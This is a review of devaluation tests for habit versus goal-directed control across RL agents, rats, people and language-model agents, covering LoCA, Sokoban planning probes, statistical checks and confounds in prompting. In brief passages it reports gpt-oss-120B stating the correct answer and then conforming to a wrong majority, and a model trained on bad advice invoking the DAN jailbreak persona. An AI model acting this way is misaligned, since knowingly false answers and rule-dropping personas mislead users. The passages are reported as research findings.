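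### What Wan and colleagues changed

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, found several faults in this measure. The score depended considerably on arbitrary settings, such as where the test episodes started and how long the agent had to reach T2. In an environment with random events, even a perfect agent sometimes ends up at the wrong place, so it is not guaranteed a score of 0. A score above 0 was also hard to interpret. The agent sees the whole world again in phase 3, so almost any learning method eventually recovers. How fast it recovers depends on exploration and on how it represents what it sees, as well as on its model.

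In every phase, this version of the test measures the average reward from starting points throughout the environment and compares it with what the best policy would earn. A method counts as adaptive if it comes close to the best policy in both phase 1 and phase 2, and as non-adaptive if it does so only in phase 1. If it fails in phase 1, the result is inconclusive, as it would be for a rat that never learned to press the lever. Phase 3 becomes an optional check that the method could learn the new task at all.

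| Method | How it works | Adapted in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| mb-1-r | Learns a one-step model; updates the value of a random state at each step | Yes |
| mb-1-c | Same model; updates only the state it is in | No |
| mb-2-r | Learns a model that predicts two steps ahead | No |
| Sarsa(λ) | Model-free | No |
| PlaNet | Neural-network model; plans when it acts | No |
| DreamerV2 | Neural-network model; learns a policy from imagined experience | No |
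| Linear Dyna, original | Simple linear model; updates values in the background, from artificial states | No |
| Adaptive linear Dyna | The same, but updates values from states the agent has visited | Yes |
| Nonlinear Dyna Q | Neural-network version of the adaptive method | No |

The first four rows come from a grid where a quarter of all moves went in a random direction. The three model-based methods were about equally good there in phase 1. mb-1-c failed because it never visited, during phase 2, the distant states whose values had to change. mb-2-r failed because its two-step predictions were based on how the agent used to behave between the first and last state. A successor representation has the same flaw. If it was learned while the agent was heading for T1, it predicts almost no visits to T2, so it should also fail here, even though only a reward has changed.

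In phase 2, Sarsa(λ) earned more than mb-1-c and mb-2-r, the two model-based methods that failed. It kept walking to T1 and collected a reward of 1 each time, while they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. An experimenter who counted only visits to T1 would have concluded that mb-1-c and mb-2-r showed a devaluation effect. Wan and colleagues measured the reward each agent earned, so they could distinguish an agent that had switched to T2 from one that was just moving back and forth.

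PlaNet and DreamerV2 controlled a simulated two-jointed arm from camera images. When Wan and colleagues left the replay buffer alone, old records of a reward of 4 at T1 kept the predicted reward for T1 too high. When they emptied the buffer at the start of phase 2, the prediction for T1 became correct, but the network lost what it had learned about everywhere else (catastrophic forgetting). PlaNet's failure is informative because PlaNet does plan when it acts, but it planned with a wrong model.

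### LoCA since 2022

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) later got neural-network methods to pass by changing which records the buffer discards. Buffers usually discard the oldest record first. Here a new record removes the oldest one from the same neighbourhood, so new experience of T1 replaces old experience of T1 and leaves the rest intact. PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna adapted with this buffer.

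Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead divided the world among several small models. Their agents grouped states by reward and in every run ended up with one model for T1, one for T2 and one for everything else. When a classifier detected a reward that did not fit, the agent cleared the old records for that region and retrained only that model. These agents adapted faster than those with the local-forgetting buffer, including in two harder versions of the test. Both versions added noise to all rewards, and one also made the zone around T1 slippery in phase 2. The ordinary agents still failed. However, the design suits this test unusually well because it sorts states by reward and checks for surprising rewards, so its success is weaker evidence about other kinds of change.

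*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) similarly concludes only that, in the LoCA results, learning a model and searching it are not enough for an agent to revise outdated predictions while keeping valid ones. It adds that the test is narrow, because it makes a single local change to the reward and uses episodes that reset the agent.

Whether passing LoCA shows that an agent plans is open to dispute. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues hold that an agent needs an internal model of the world to change its choices in states it has not revisited. Alver and colleagues count the replay buffer as a kind of model, since it supplies accurate transitions from the past. If a buffer counts, the first claim is plausible, but the model-free agent in the corridors then also has a model, although it only used old records to correct stored predictions. mb-1-r is close to that agent,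 because it propagated T1's lower reward one state at a time in the background and looked only one step ahead when it acted. LoCA can show that an agent keeps knowledge of what leads to what and uses it somewhere, but not that it uses this knowledge when it chooses.

### Plans inside a network trained without a model

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives good reason not to assume that a devaluation effect in a model-free-trained network is one of these imitations of planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues studied DRC, a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid and can make the puzzle unsolvable with one wrong push. DRC processes each position three times before it moves. They trained it for 250 million steps with a standard model-free method.

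DRC agents behaved like planners. They outperformed MuZero at Sokoban and solved more levels when given extra time to compute. Bush and colleagues wanted evidence from inside the network that did not depend on this behaviour. To count as planning, the network had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

First they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict one property from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would next step onto it, and from which direction. These probes did far better than equivalent probes that were given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

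Some of these routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In some examples, the network began a direct route that could not work and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the routes became steadily more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of computation. Across successive versions of the network from early training, extra computation reliably helped only once the probes could decode good plans.

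Finally, the researchers altered the agent's plans. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the agent's activations at the squares of the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route when the patterns came from trained and from untrained probes.

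| Layer altered | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: untrained probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The probes alone would not prove much, because any competent network's activity must carry some information about its next actions. The alterations are stronger evidence, because a small change to the represented route redirected the agent for a whole episode. The claim that the network evaluates its plans is the least well supported, resting mainly on chosen examples. Results also varied widely between untrained probes, so a comparison based on only one could mislead.

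It is unclear how far the result extends. DRC keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board, which suits a puzzle made of squares. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

Every target in Sokoban gives the same reward, so these experiments did not test whether the plans depend on the value of an outcome. An experimenter could test this by training the network with red and blue boxes that have separate rewards, and with a display that shows the reward for each colour. The experimenter would then set the reward for red boxes to zero, in a combination of rewards that training never included, and hold the agent still while reading its planned routes before the first move. If the routes for red boxes disappear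 and those for blue boxes remain, the devaluation has changed a plan. If the agent ignores red boxes while the probes still show routes for them, something other than the plan is controlling its behaviour.

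## When a sensitive agent looks insensitive

An agent that keeps working for a devalued outcome behaves no differently from its control, so the test gives a null result. A habit produces this result, but so does a test that fails to detect that the agent's behavior depends on the outcome's value. *Stimulus control of habits* warns that experimenters who define habits by insensitivity alone may mistake confused animals for habitual ones.

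Devaluing an outcome can change what an agent does only if the agent has learned which outcome its action brings, the outcome's worth to the agent falls, and the lower worth affects whether it takes the action. In the model-based formula, Q(a) = Σ P(o | a) · r(o), an action keeps its value if the agent lacks P(o | a) or if r(o) never changes. In either case, the agent will keep taking the action without having formed a habit.

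### A devaluation that did not take

Pool and colleagues (2022) and Gera and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, in which people pressed keys for two snacks and then ate one of them until it no longer appealed. Neither team found that three days of training made people less sensitive to devaluation than one day. In both studies, most people in both training groups pressed for the devalued snack almost as much as before. The teams concluded that the task creates habits within a day, so longer training adds little.

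In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) proposed instead that many of these people still wanted the snack. Participants knew that nobody would make them eat what they earned during the test. Some may have wanted it for later, some may have stopped eating early because they feared being judged, and some may have pressed out of boredom. Gera and colleagues had reported in their supplementary material that the participants for whom the devaluation worked least well looked most habitual.

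To devalue an outcome more reliably, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money in a test of 123 students. One abstract picture signalled that a certain key could earn a diamond, and another that a different key could earn a gold bar of equal value. After training, the students rated which outcome went with each picture, and the researchers excluded 16 who had not learned this. Of the remaining 107, 55 had trained for one day and 52 for three. The students then saw a message that one outcome, such as gold, would from then on lose them money. They rated how pleasant they found each outcome, from −5 to 5, and went straight on to an extinction test.

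Both training groups pressed much less for the devalued outcome, and the amount of training made no significant difference (p = 0.166). The researchers then sorted participants as the earlier teams had. Each person's score was the change in pressing for the valued outcome from training to test, minus the change for the devalued one, so a score near zero indicates insensitivity. The best-fitting grouping put 71 people in a clearly sensitive group and 36 in a less sensitive one. About a third of participants therefore appeared habitual, compared with a majority in the earlier studies, and even their average score was comparable to that of the sensitive groups in those studies. The less sensitive group included 44% of the people with one day of training but only 23% of those with three, the opposite of what habit formation predicts.

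The 36 less sensitive people also rated the devalued outcome 1.28 standard deviations more pleasant than the other 71 did. Across all participants, those with a larger gap between the two ratings also changed their pressing more (rank correlation 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the earlier data and found a similar relation between changes in pleasantness and changes in pressing, with correlations of 0.20 in the data from Pool and colleagues and 0.28 in the data from Gera and colleagues. They found no such relation for changes in hunger.

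These correlations are weak, with the largest accounting for about a tenth of the variation in people's ranks, so failed devaluation need not explain every case of persistence. The study also had no group that ate to satiety, and part of the drop in apparent habits could come from using money or from an explicit instruction that made people think about their choices. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reply that the tasks in which longer training has strengthened habits also used instructions. The link between liking and pressing does not depend on this comparison, because it also appears within each of the earlier datasets.

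The sorting score can make people who pressed slowly during training look insensitive. Suppose one person presses 0.2 times a second for each outcome during training and never presses for the devalued one at test, while pressing for the other stays the same. This person scores 0.2. A second person presses 4 times a second and slows to 3 for the devalued outcome, which gives a score of 1. The first person looks less sensitive despite giving up the devalued outcome completely. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found such cases in their own less sensitive group. Dividing by the training rate corrects the order, because the first person now presses at 0% of the old rate and the second at 75%. A network that seldom picked up keys before devaluation needs the same correction.

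In artificial agents, a devaluation can fail because the network cannot detect the signal. If every chest in training was brown, the network may recognise chests by shape alone and treat a grey one like any other. Averaging over networks can hide this failure. Suppose 12 of 20 networks learn that grey chests are worthless and open the other chest first in 95% of consumption tests, while the other 8 learn nothing and choose at random. The average is 77%, which looks like a successful devaluation. The 8 networks would then keep fetching keys, and the experimenter might report that 40% had formed habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues recommend checking the devaluation for each individual.

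They also recommend giving the devalued outcome a negative value. Suppose the toy agent, which can only do A or wait, learns only half of any drop in X's worth. If the experimenter lowers X from 1 to 0, the agent values it at 0.5, the same as waiting, and still chooses A half the time. If X is lowered to −1 instead, the agent values it at 0 and chooses A with probability 0.12. However, a penalty can give the agent a new reason to end episodes early.

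### Not knowing what the action brings

In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017) tested rats at four stages of training. The rats pressed a single lever for pellets, on a schedule that made a reward available about once a minute. Before the devaluation test, each rat had an hour of free access to the pellets on one day and to ordinary chow on another. In a separate test without any meal, the rats could press either the lever they knew or an unfamiliar one.

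| Training sessions | Rats | Less pressing after pellets than after chow? | More pressing on the trained lever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | Not detected (p = 0.99) | Not detected (p = 0.12) |
| 8 | 11 | Not detected (p = 0.38) | Yes |
| 16 | 10 | Yes (p < 0.0005) | Yes |
| 31 | The same 10 | Not detected (p = 0.18) | Yes |

A devaluation test alone would have given the same result after 2 training sessions as after 31. But rats with 2 sessions did not reliably distinguish the trained lever from one that had never brought them food, so they can hardly have had a habit of pressing the trained lever. Iguchi and colleagues describe this early stage as exploration, and also allow that the rats were still learning what the lever did.

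The rats with 2, 8 and 16 sessions of training pressed about equally after filling up on pellets, but those with 16 sessions pressed more than the others after filling up on chow. The less trained rats may therefore have been pressing too little for devaluation to have much effect. The result after 31 sessions is weak evidence of a habit, because it comes from ten rats and the estimated effect was not small (partial η² = 0.19, meaning that devaluation accounted for 19% of the variation left after removing other sources).

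Missing knowledge may also explain persistence in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) discusses work by Gillan and colleagues on patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who kept responding for devalued outcomes more than healthy people did. In one task, the patients' failures correlated with how well they knew which response earned which outcome, but not with how well they knew which response each stimulus called for. In another, brain imaging linked their persistence to overactivity in the caudate, which earlier research had tied to goal-directed control, and found no difference in the putamen, which is associated with habits. De Wit and colleagues therefore favour impaired goal-directed control over excessive habit as the explanation. The correlation doesn't establish that poor knowledge caused the persistence, but it makes overactive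 habits alone a less likely explanation.

Many artificial agents lack this knowledge by design. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 whenever a chest opens and learns only how much reward each action brings. It has no separate outcome value r(o) that the experimenter could lower. Even a planner can have this gap if its model predicts that using a key will bring a reward of 1 but not that the reward comes from a chest. It would keep fetching keys after chests were devalued, even though it plans every step.

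Testing saved copies from several stages of training helps expose such an agent. If it was already insensitive early in training, long practice did not cause the insensitivity. The experimenter can also test the agent's knowledge directly before devaluing anything. In the maze where round keys open red chests, the experimenter can place the agent midway between a red and a blue chest, give it a round key, and record where it goes. A correct choice shows that the agent can use the key, but not that it takes the chest into account when deciding whether to pick the key up.

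### A new worth that the agent has not experienced

In 1991, Balleine and Dickinson reported that an outcome could become aversive to rats without affecting how hard they worked for it. In a single session, they trained thirsty rats to press a lever for a sucrose solution, then gave them an injection that made them ill. The rats pressed less only if they tasted the sucrose again before the test. If the illness had made sucrose a signal of further illness, the one pairing should have reduced pressing without this second taste. Balleine and Dickinson called the effect of the second taste incentive learning, in which an animal learns an outcome's current value by consuming it.

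In 1992 and 1994, Rescorla challenged the claim that rats must taste a devalued outcome again before they respond less for it. He trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for pellets and the other for sucrose solution, then paired one of the outcomes with illness once. In a choice test, the rats less often made the response that had earned that outcome, although they had not tasted it since.

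Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, offered a way to reconcile the results. In Balleine and Dickinson's chambers, a rat had to push a panel to reach the reward after pressing the lever. Rescorla's chambers did not have this step, so his rats' responses were closer to the reward. To test whether this distance matters, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to make two responses in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sucrose solution. They made eight rats ill immediately after a session with sucrose and the other eight after a six-hour delay, so that the second group would not connect the illness with the sucrose.

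In extinction the next day, the rats that had immediately become ill made the response nearest the reward less often than the others (F(1,14) = 11.9), but made the earlier response just as often. In a second experiment, all 16 rats immediately became ill. Half then drank sucrose and half drank water in the chamber, with the lever and chain removed. Tasting the sucrose reduced the earlier response (F(1,14) = 7.0) but had no further effect on the response nearest the reward. When the rats could later earn sucrose again, the two groups behaved alike, so the extra taste had not simply strengthened the aversion.

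Balleine and colleagues suggest that the sight of the lever or chain nearest the reward excites the rat through a direct association with sucrose. In their view, this association weakens as soon as sucrose becomes aversive, while the earlier response depends on a value the rat has to learn by consuming the sucrose. This account comes from one side of the dispute. The experiments support the claim that distance from the reward matters, but Rescorla's studies also used hungry rats, two outcomes and a choice test, and any of these could have contributed to his different result.

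Incentive learning is mainly a problem after a single pairing with illness. With several pairings, the rat tastes the food again on the second one, and a rat that eats to satiety experiences the food losing its appeal. A consumption test after the lever test cannot detect the problem, because a rat that rejects the food may have learned its new value only by tasting it in that test.

The maze agent fetches a key and then opens a chest, which is the response nearest the reward. Suppose one part of the agent chooses actions near chests, another predicts the rewards used for planning, and devaluation training changes only the first part. The agent leaves grey chests alone, so it passes the consumption test, but it still fetches keys because its planner values a chest at 1. PlaNet had a similar fault in the LoCA experiments, where old records kept its predicted reward too high.

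The experimenter should check the agent's predicted reward for a grey chest, if the design allows it. If the prediction is still close to 1, the agent can keep opening worthless chests, with no keys available, until the prediction falls. The key test is informative only after this drop, and even then a greedy agent may make the same choice.

### Five failed attempts to induce a habit

Five experiments by de Wit and colleagues, which compared shorter with longer training, show that a devaluation test can detect goal-directed control but fail to detect the effects of practice. In one, people pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks, and the researchers then disconnected the electrode on one wrist. The last column gives a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if longer training has no effect on sensitivity than if it has one.

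| Task | People | Training compared | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
| Avoid loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.71 |
| Earn coins under time pressure | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | 4.04 |
| Earn snacks, New York | 64 | 1 or 3 days | 3.96 |
| Earn snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 or 3 days | 3.71 |

In every experiment, people responded less for the devalued outcome than for the valued one. In the shock experiment, their responses fell by 74% for the disconnected electrode and by 2% for the other. But none of the experiments gave convincing evidence that longer training made people less sensitive. The noise experiment came closest (p = 0.062), but people trained for 96 trials were no less sensitive than people trained for 4.

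De Wit and colleagues conclude that current tests mostly measure goal-directed control. A person with a strong habit may feel an urge to respond to a familiar signal but suppress it, and so behave like someone with no habit. De Wit and colleagues also acknowledge that their training may have been too short, and cite a diary study in which everyday habits took an average of 66 days to form.

In *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol*, Oh and Collins found evidence of such suppression. People learned which keys to press at different places in a maze, practised for 200 or 600 trials, and then learned a second context in which some of the keys had swapped. When responding within 0.5 to 1 second, the people with more practice showed a stronger bias towards the old keys (p = 0.009). After 2.5 to 3 seconds, the groups no longer differed reliably (p = 0.275). The analysis covered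 only 73 people, because about half of the eligible participants failed the criteria for attention, learning or effort.

An artificial agent's score in a devaluation test also depends on the strength of both its habit and its goal-directed control. In the earlier example of Han and colleagues' robot, the habitual intention had 80% of the weight. Doubling the standard deviation of the goal-directed intention would raise the habit's share to 94% without changing the habit itself. An agent that searches ahead can likewise persist because its search stops before it gets from the key to the chest. Rerunning the test with more search steps would reveal this.

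Different tests may not measure the same thing. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) compared six tasks meant to measure habits, including two devaluation tasks, and found no evidence of overlap between the approaches. Insensitivity in one task is therefore a poor basis for calling an agent habitual in general.

### How strong is a null result?

A non-significant difference is compatible with no effect, but it may also be compatible with a large one. In an equivalence test, the experimenter chooses the smallest effect that would matter and then checks whether the data rule out effects of that size or larger. The usual method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check whether it lies entirely between plus and minus that size.

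Suppose the experimenter measures D, the difference in log-odds from the choice test, in several independently trained networks. D was −4.8 for the toy planner, and the experimenter decides that a D below −1.2 or above +1.2 would matter. Across the networks, D averages −0.3 with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Networks | p-value for D = 0 | 90% confidence interval | Bayes factor, D = 0 against D = −1.2 |
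|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.68 | −1.73 to 1.13 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.38 | −0.88 to 0.28 | 25 |

Neither result is significant, and the smaller experiment has the higher p-value. But only the larger experiment supports the claim that these networks are insensitive, because its confidence interval excludes −1.2, an effect large enough to matter. The smaller experiment tested only five networks, and an effect of that size is still possible given its results.

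The Bayes factor in this example is

BF = P(data | D = 0) / P(data | D = −1.2).

If we treat the standard error s as known, this equals exp[((m + 1.2)² − m²) / (2s²)], where m is the average D. For 20 networks, s² = 1.5²/20 = 0.1125 and the exponent is 0.72/0.225 = 3.2, which gives about 25. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand should now give D = 0 a probability of 0.96. The strongest result from de Wit and colleagues, 4.04, would raise that probability only from 0.50 to 0.80.

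Both methods depend on the alternative the experimenter chooses. Results from even five networks would be strong evidence against D = −4.8, so they could show that the networks are not full planners without showing that the networks are insensitive. The experimenter should set the limits before looking at the data.

### A positive test for habits

In the main experiment of *Stimulus control of habits*, each of two signals had its own lever. After their pellets had become aversive, rats still pressed mainly the lever that matched the signal. This is evidence of a habit in addition to the missing devaluation effect, because a confused rat would have pressed the levers indiscriminately.

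In a second experiment, the researchers made one of the signals less reliable by rewarding presses on its lever on only half of the signal's presentations during the last three training sessions. Rats with the aversion then pressed that lever less than control rats did, while the reliable signal still produced no detectable devaluation effect. Because the same rats were sensitive to devaluation under the less reliable signal, their apparent insensitivity under the reliable one is hard to attribute to a devaluation that failed or a test that could not detect one.

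The match between signal and response is not enough on its own, because rats under the unreliable signal still favoured the correct lever even though they were sensitive to the pellets' value. A planner that wrongly believed the pellets were still good would also press the correct lever under each signal. Experimenters therefore need the match, insensitivity to the pellets' value, and independent evidence that the devaluation worked.

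The researchers also suggest that they may have devalued the wrong feature. Illness may have spoiled the taste of the pellets, while the rats may have been pressing because pellets relieve hunger. The same mismatch could occur with an artificial agent. If the agent has learned to pursue the flash that appears when a chest opens, removing the chest's reward but leaving the flash does not devalue what the agent is pursuing.

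In the maze, wall colour could signal which of two levers releases a chest, and the chests could be identical for both levers. After chests become worthless, an agent with a habit should keep pulling the lever that matches the walls. The experimenter should put an agent known to plan through the same devaluation and test. If the known planner also keeps pulling that lever, the procedure is at fault.

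Showing that keys have become a goal requires a different experiment. Suppose the agent has learned, in rooms without keys, that a button opens a door. The experimenter then places a key behind the door in a maze with worthless chests. A habit of walking up to visible keys would not make the agent press the button, so pressing it suggests that the agent wants the key. An equal number of trials with nothing behind the door would show whether the agent presses the button even when there is no key to reach.

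### Checks before calling persistence a habit or a goal

1. Confirm that the agent performed the action often enough before devaluation for a fall to show, and report the change relative to that rate.
2. Test what the agent knows about the action's outcome, both before devaluation and at earlier stages of training.
3. Run a consumption test for every network separately, using a copy so that this test cannot teach the agent anything before the main one.
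4. Read the predicted value of the devalued outcome where possible, and let the agent experience the outcome again if the prediction has not fallen.
5. Put a known planner through the same procedure, and give the tested agent more time or search steps if its design allows.
6. Fix the smallest effect that matters in advance, train enough networks, and report an equivalence test or a Bayes factor.
7. For a claim of habit, show that the response follows its own signal and continues after both chests and keys have lost their worth.
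8. For a claim that keys are a goal, show that the agent stops fetching keys once they lose their own worth, and that before then it will use an unfamiliar method to get them.

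## Language-model agents: training text, wording and internal evidence

Unlike a rat, a language model has very probably been trained on descriptions of devaluation experiments. Its training text is likely to include the textbook finding that briefly trained animals stop working for a devalued food while heavily trained animals keep working. If an experimenter tells a language-model agent that it has pulled a lever ten thousand times, the agent may keep pulling because such stories usually continue that way, or stop at once because a sensible character would. Either way, its choice need not depend on anything it has learned from pulling levers.

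A model's response may simply be what its training text makes likely after a given input, which Schulz and Scheuber call the extrapolation explanation. Their main example is a study by Ben-Zion and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 a clinical anxiety questionnaire. The score rose when a story about a traumatic event preceded the questionnaire, and fell partway back when a relaxation text followed the story. Published writing describes how people answer such questions after a trauma, so GPT-4 could have produced both changes without any process resembling anxiety. The controls from animal research cannot rule this out, because they depend on the subject not having encountered such descriptions.

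### Recognising a famous experiment

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, repeated classic psychology experiments on language models. The prompts either named the experiment or presented the same task as routine work, and they used either the textbook materials or invented content with the same structure.

In the Asch conformity experiment, several people working for the experimenter give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of participants go along with them. Three models almost never followed the majority (at most 0.9% of trials) when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt named it, gpt-oss-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, followed the majority in 83.3% of textbook trials and 39.2% of trials with invented symbols, while the two Llama models still ignored the majority. In answers where gpt-oss-120B conformed,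 it stated the correct length and then gave the majority's answer instead.

The model may have recognised the experiment and acted out the known result, or it may have taken the name as an instruction to conform. Bose suggests naming the wrong experiment to separate these explanations, but has not yet tried it. Either way, a phrase in the prompt produced an effect that the plain task did not.

Not every famous effect appears this way. gpt-oss-120b showed essentially no sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because one has already invested in it, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. Of the famous effects, this is the closest to a devaluation test. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) also found that recognising a study is neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing its result. Two models usually identified the Trust Game, in which one player decides how much money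 to entrust to another, but did not behave as its human participants had. In another study, gpt-oss-120b reproduced the human result without knowing the source.

An experimenter therefore has to check the particular model and task. A devaluation test should use invented names for actions and outcomes, and leave out levers, pellets and the word "habit". Adding a condition that names the experiment shows whether the model can act out the textbook finding when prompted. If that condition changes the result, the experimenter should show a separate copy of the model the version that doesn't name the experiment and ask what it reminds it of.

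### When a devaluation sounds like an instruction

A language model may take "X is now worthless" as a request to stop doing A, the action that produces X. Someone who tells an assistant that a report is no longer needed, for example, usually wants it to stop writing. An agent that follows this implied request will do A less, as would an agent that had been working to get X. Following the request may itself be goal-directed, if the agent acts to satisfy the user, but it does not show that the agent had been doing A to get X.

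Giving an action two outcomes can help show whether an agent has updated an outcome's value or taken the message as a request to give up the action. Suppose action A brings outcomes X and Z, each worth 1, and action B brings an outcome worth 0.5. After the agent is told that X is now worthless, A is still worth 1. A softmax agent with β = 4 that uses the updated values should choose A over B with probability 0.88. An agent that took the message as a request to give up A will switch to B.

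Sentences unrelated to the outcome's value can also have large effects. Bose tested how wording affects choices between a sure result and a gamble, naming the experiment and describing the options as gains or losses. gpt-oss-120B chose the sure option 99.4% of the time for gains and 37.5% for losses, a difference of 0.62. Adding a sentence that described the model as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others reversed the difference to −0.32. If a devaluation message changes the prompt's tone or gives the agent a new role, the control prompt should include the same change.

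### Forecasts and told copies

Schulz and Scheuber propose having other models predict the result before running the experiment. Each forecasting model reads the input and a description of the measurement, then predicts the result once for a person and once for a language model, under several wordings. There should be at least two forecasters, from developers other than the subject's. A copy of the subject would be a poor forecaster because its prediction might match the result only because both came from the same weights.

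If the forecasts get the direction and approximate size of a change right, researchers cannot tell from the experiment whether the change came from a state inside the model or from the model continuing the text, though the model may still have the state. If the forecasts miss a change that reappears in repeated runs, researchers have a reason to look inside the network for its cause.

Schulz and Scheuber tried this on the anxiety study. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B all said they did not know the study and predicted the direction and size of the rise and the fall. When Schulz and Scheuber reran the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation text than any forecaster had predicted. They have tested only this one published result and have not measured how often the method is wrong.

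A correct forecast is not very informative in an ordinary devaluation test, because almost any reader would predict that an agent stops working for something worthless, and an agent that calculates values will stop too. Forecasts are more informative when the expected story and the values favor different actions. If forecasters expect a heavily trained agent to persist and it does, the experimenter needs further evidence to attribute the persistence to training.

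Forecasts also need an input that the forecasters can read, but an agent trained by rewards may carry its history in its weights. The alternative is to test a "told copy", the model as it was before this training, with the training examples or a description of the history in its prompt throughout the test. Suppose an agent has earned outcome X by taking action A for thousands of episodes, and it keeps choosing A after X becomes worthless. If the told copy also keeps choosing A, having the history in the prompt is enough to produce the result. If the told copy stops choosing A, training had an effect that the prompt did not.

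The second conclusion requires checking that the told copy can use such a description, for example by asking it which action would earn X. Even if it can, Schulz and Scheuber consider this weaker evidence than a missed forecast, because reading about training may affect a model differently from undergoing it.

A told copy is most useful for testing claims about habits. If both the trained agent and the told copy give up A, the match is not evidence against goal-directed control, because the copy may have worked out from the description that A is pointless. Schulz and Scheuber are testing a stricter claim, that a machine shares a particular process with people, and the match does not settle that claim.

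An experimenter can also give some agents a false training history. If an agent trained for ten episodes persists when told in its prompt that it had ten thousand, but stops when told it had ten, the description is controlling its behaviour.

### Other explanations and the audit of 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber list nine explanations that a study should rule out before attributing a machine's behaviour to a process it shares with people. The table shows how these explanations apply to devaluation tests.

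| Explanation | Example in a devaluation test | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from text | The agent persists as heavily trained subjects do in textbooks | Forecast or told copy |
| Persona | Rewards have strengthened a character learned from text, such as an obsessive collector | Ask an untrained copy to play the character, or remove the internal feature linked to it |
| Instrument | A test designed for people measures something else in the model | Compare it with another behavioural measure |
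| Response style | The model prefers the first option listed | Change the order; report refusals by condition |
| Surface features | The trained behaviour appears only in the training format | Test other formats |
| Scorer | A model that classifies the agent's actions is biased | Compare with human raters |
| General damage | The agent has become less capable overall | Test unrelated abilities |
| Training mechanics | Extra training steps caused the change | Same number of steps on neutral data |
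| Published items | The model repeats answers to a published test | New or paraphrased items |

Personas are hard to exclude because rewards can bring out one that the prompt doesn't describe. Schulz and Scheuber cite a case in which researchers rewarded a model for giving incorrect advice. The model then mentioned characters such as DAN more often in its reasoning. DAN is a persona that users invented to get models to drop their safety rules.

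They also audited 43 studies, most of which applied terms such as "anxious" or "helpless" to machines. Of the 36 that tried to induce a state, 27 did not test the extrapolation explanation. The explanation did not apply to the other nine, because the agents had never trained on text or every condition used the same input. The remaining seven studies measured models without inducing a state. None of the studies of machines trained on text measured a forecast or ran a told copy.

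In 13 studies, the study's own data supported an alternative explanation. In 12 of these, a description, an instruction or a change in the input's content was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect. Three studies compared a named psychiatric theory with its rivals, and none gave a conclusive result.

Two language models rated every study, first Claude Opus 5.5 and then GPT-6 Astra, which did not see the first ratings. They agreed on how to classify 41 studies but agreed less often on which alternative explanations a study had excluded. No human has checked the ratings, and models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. The finding that no study ran a told copy or a forecast is easier to verify than the judgements about partial support, because a reader can check a paper's methods for either one.

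### A devaluation experiment that nobody has run

Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment to test whether weak goal-directed control or excessive habit explains why some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, like Gillan's patients, keep responding for worthless outcomes.

In the proposed experiment, a language-model agent earns rewards by responding to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains much longer. The experimenter then devalues the outcome, with or without announcing the change. The experimenter also tests whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome, and silences the pathway inside the network that links cues directly to responses.

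| Explanation of persistence | Brief and extended training | Knowledge of outcomes | After silencing the cue-to-response pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Agent persists after both | Poor | Still persists |
| Excess habit | Agent persists only after extended training | Intact | Responds to devaluation |

Schulz and Scheuber have not run this experiment, so these are predictions. They expect the first two tests to be less informative because published text already describes habits that appear after long training, and forecasters may predict that pattern. Silencing changes the network but not the input, so the input gives no basis for predicting its effect. But silencing requires separate components for habits and goals, which current networks rarely have.

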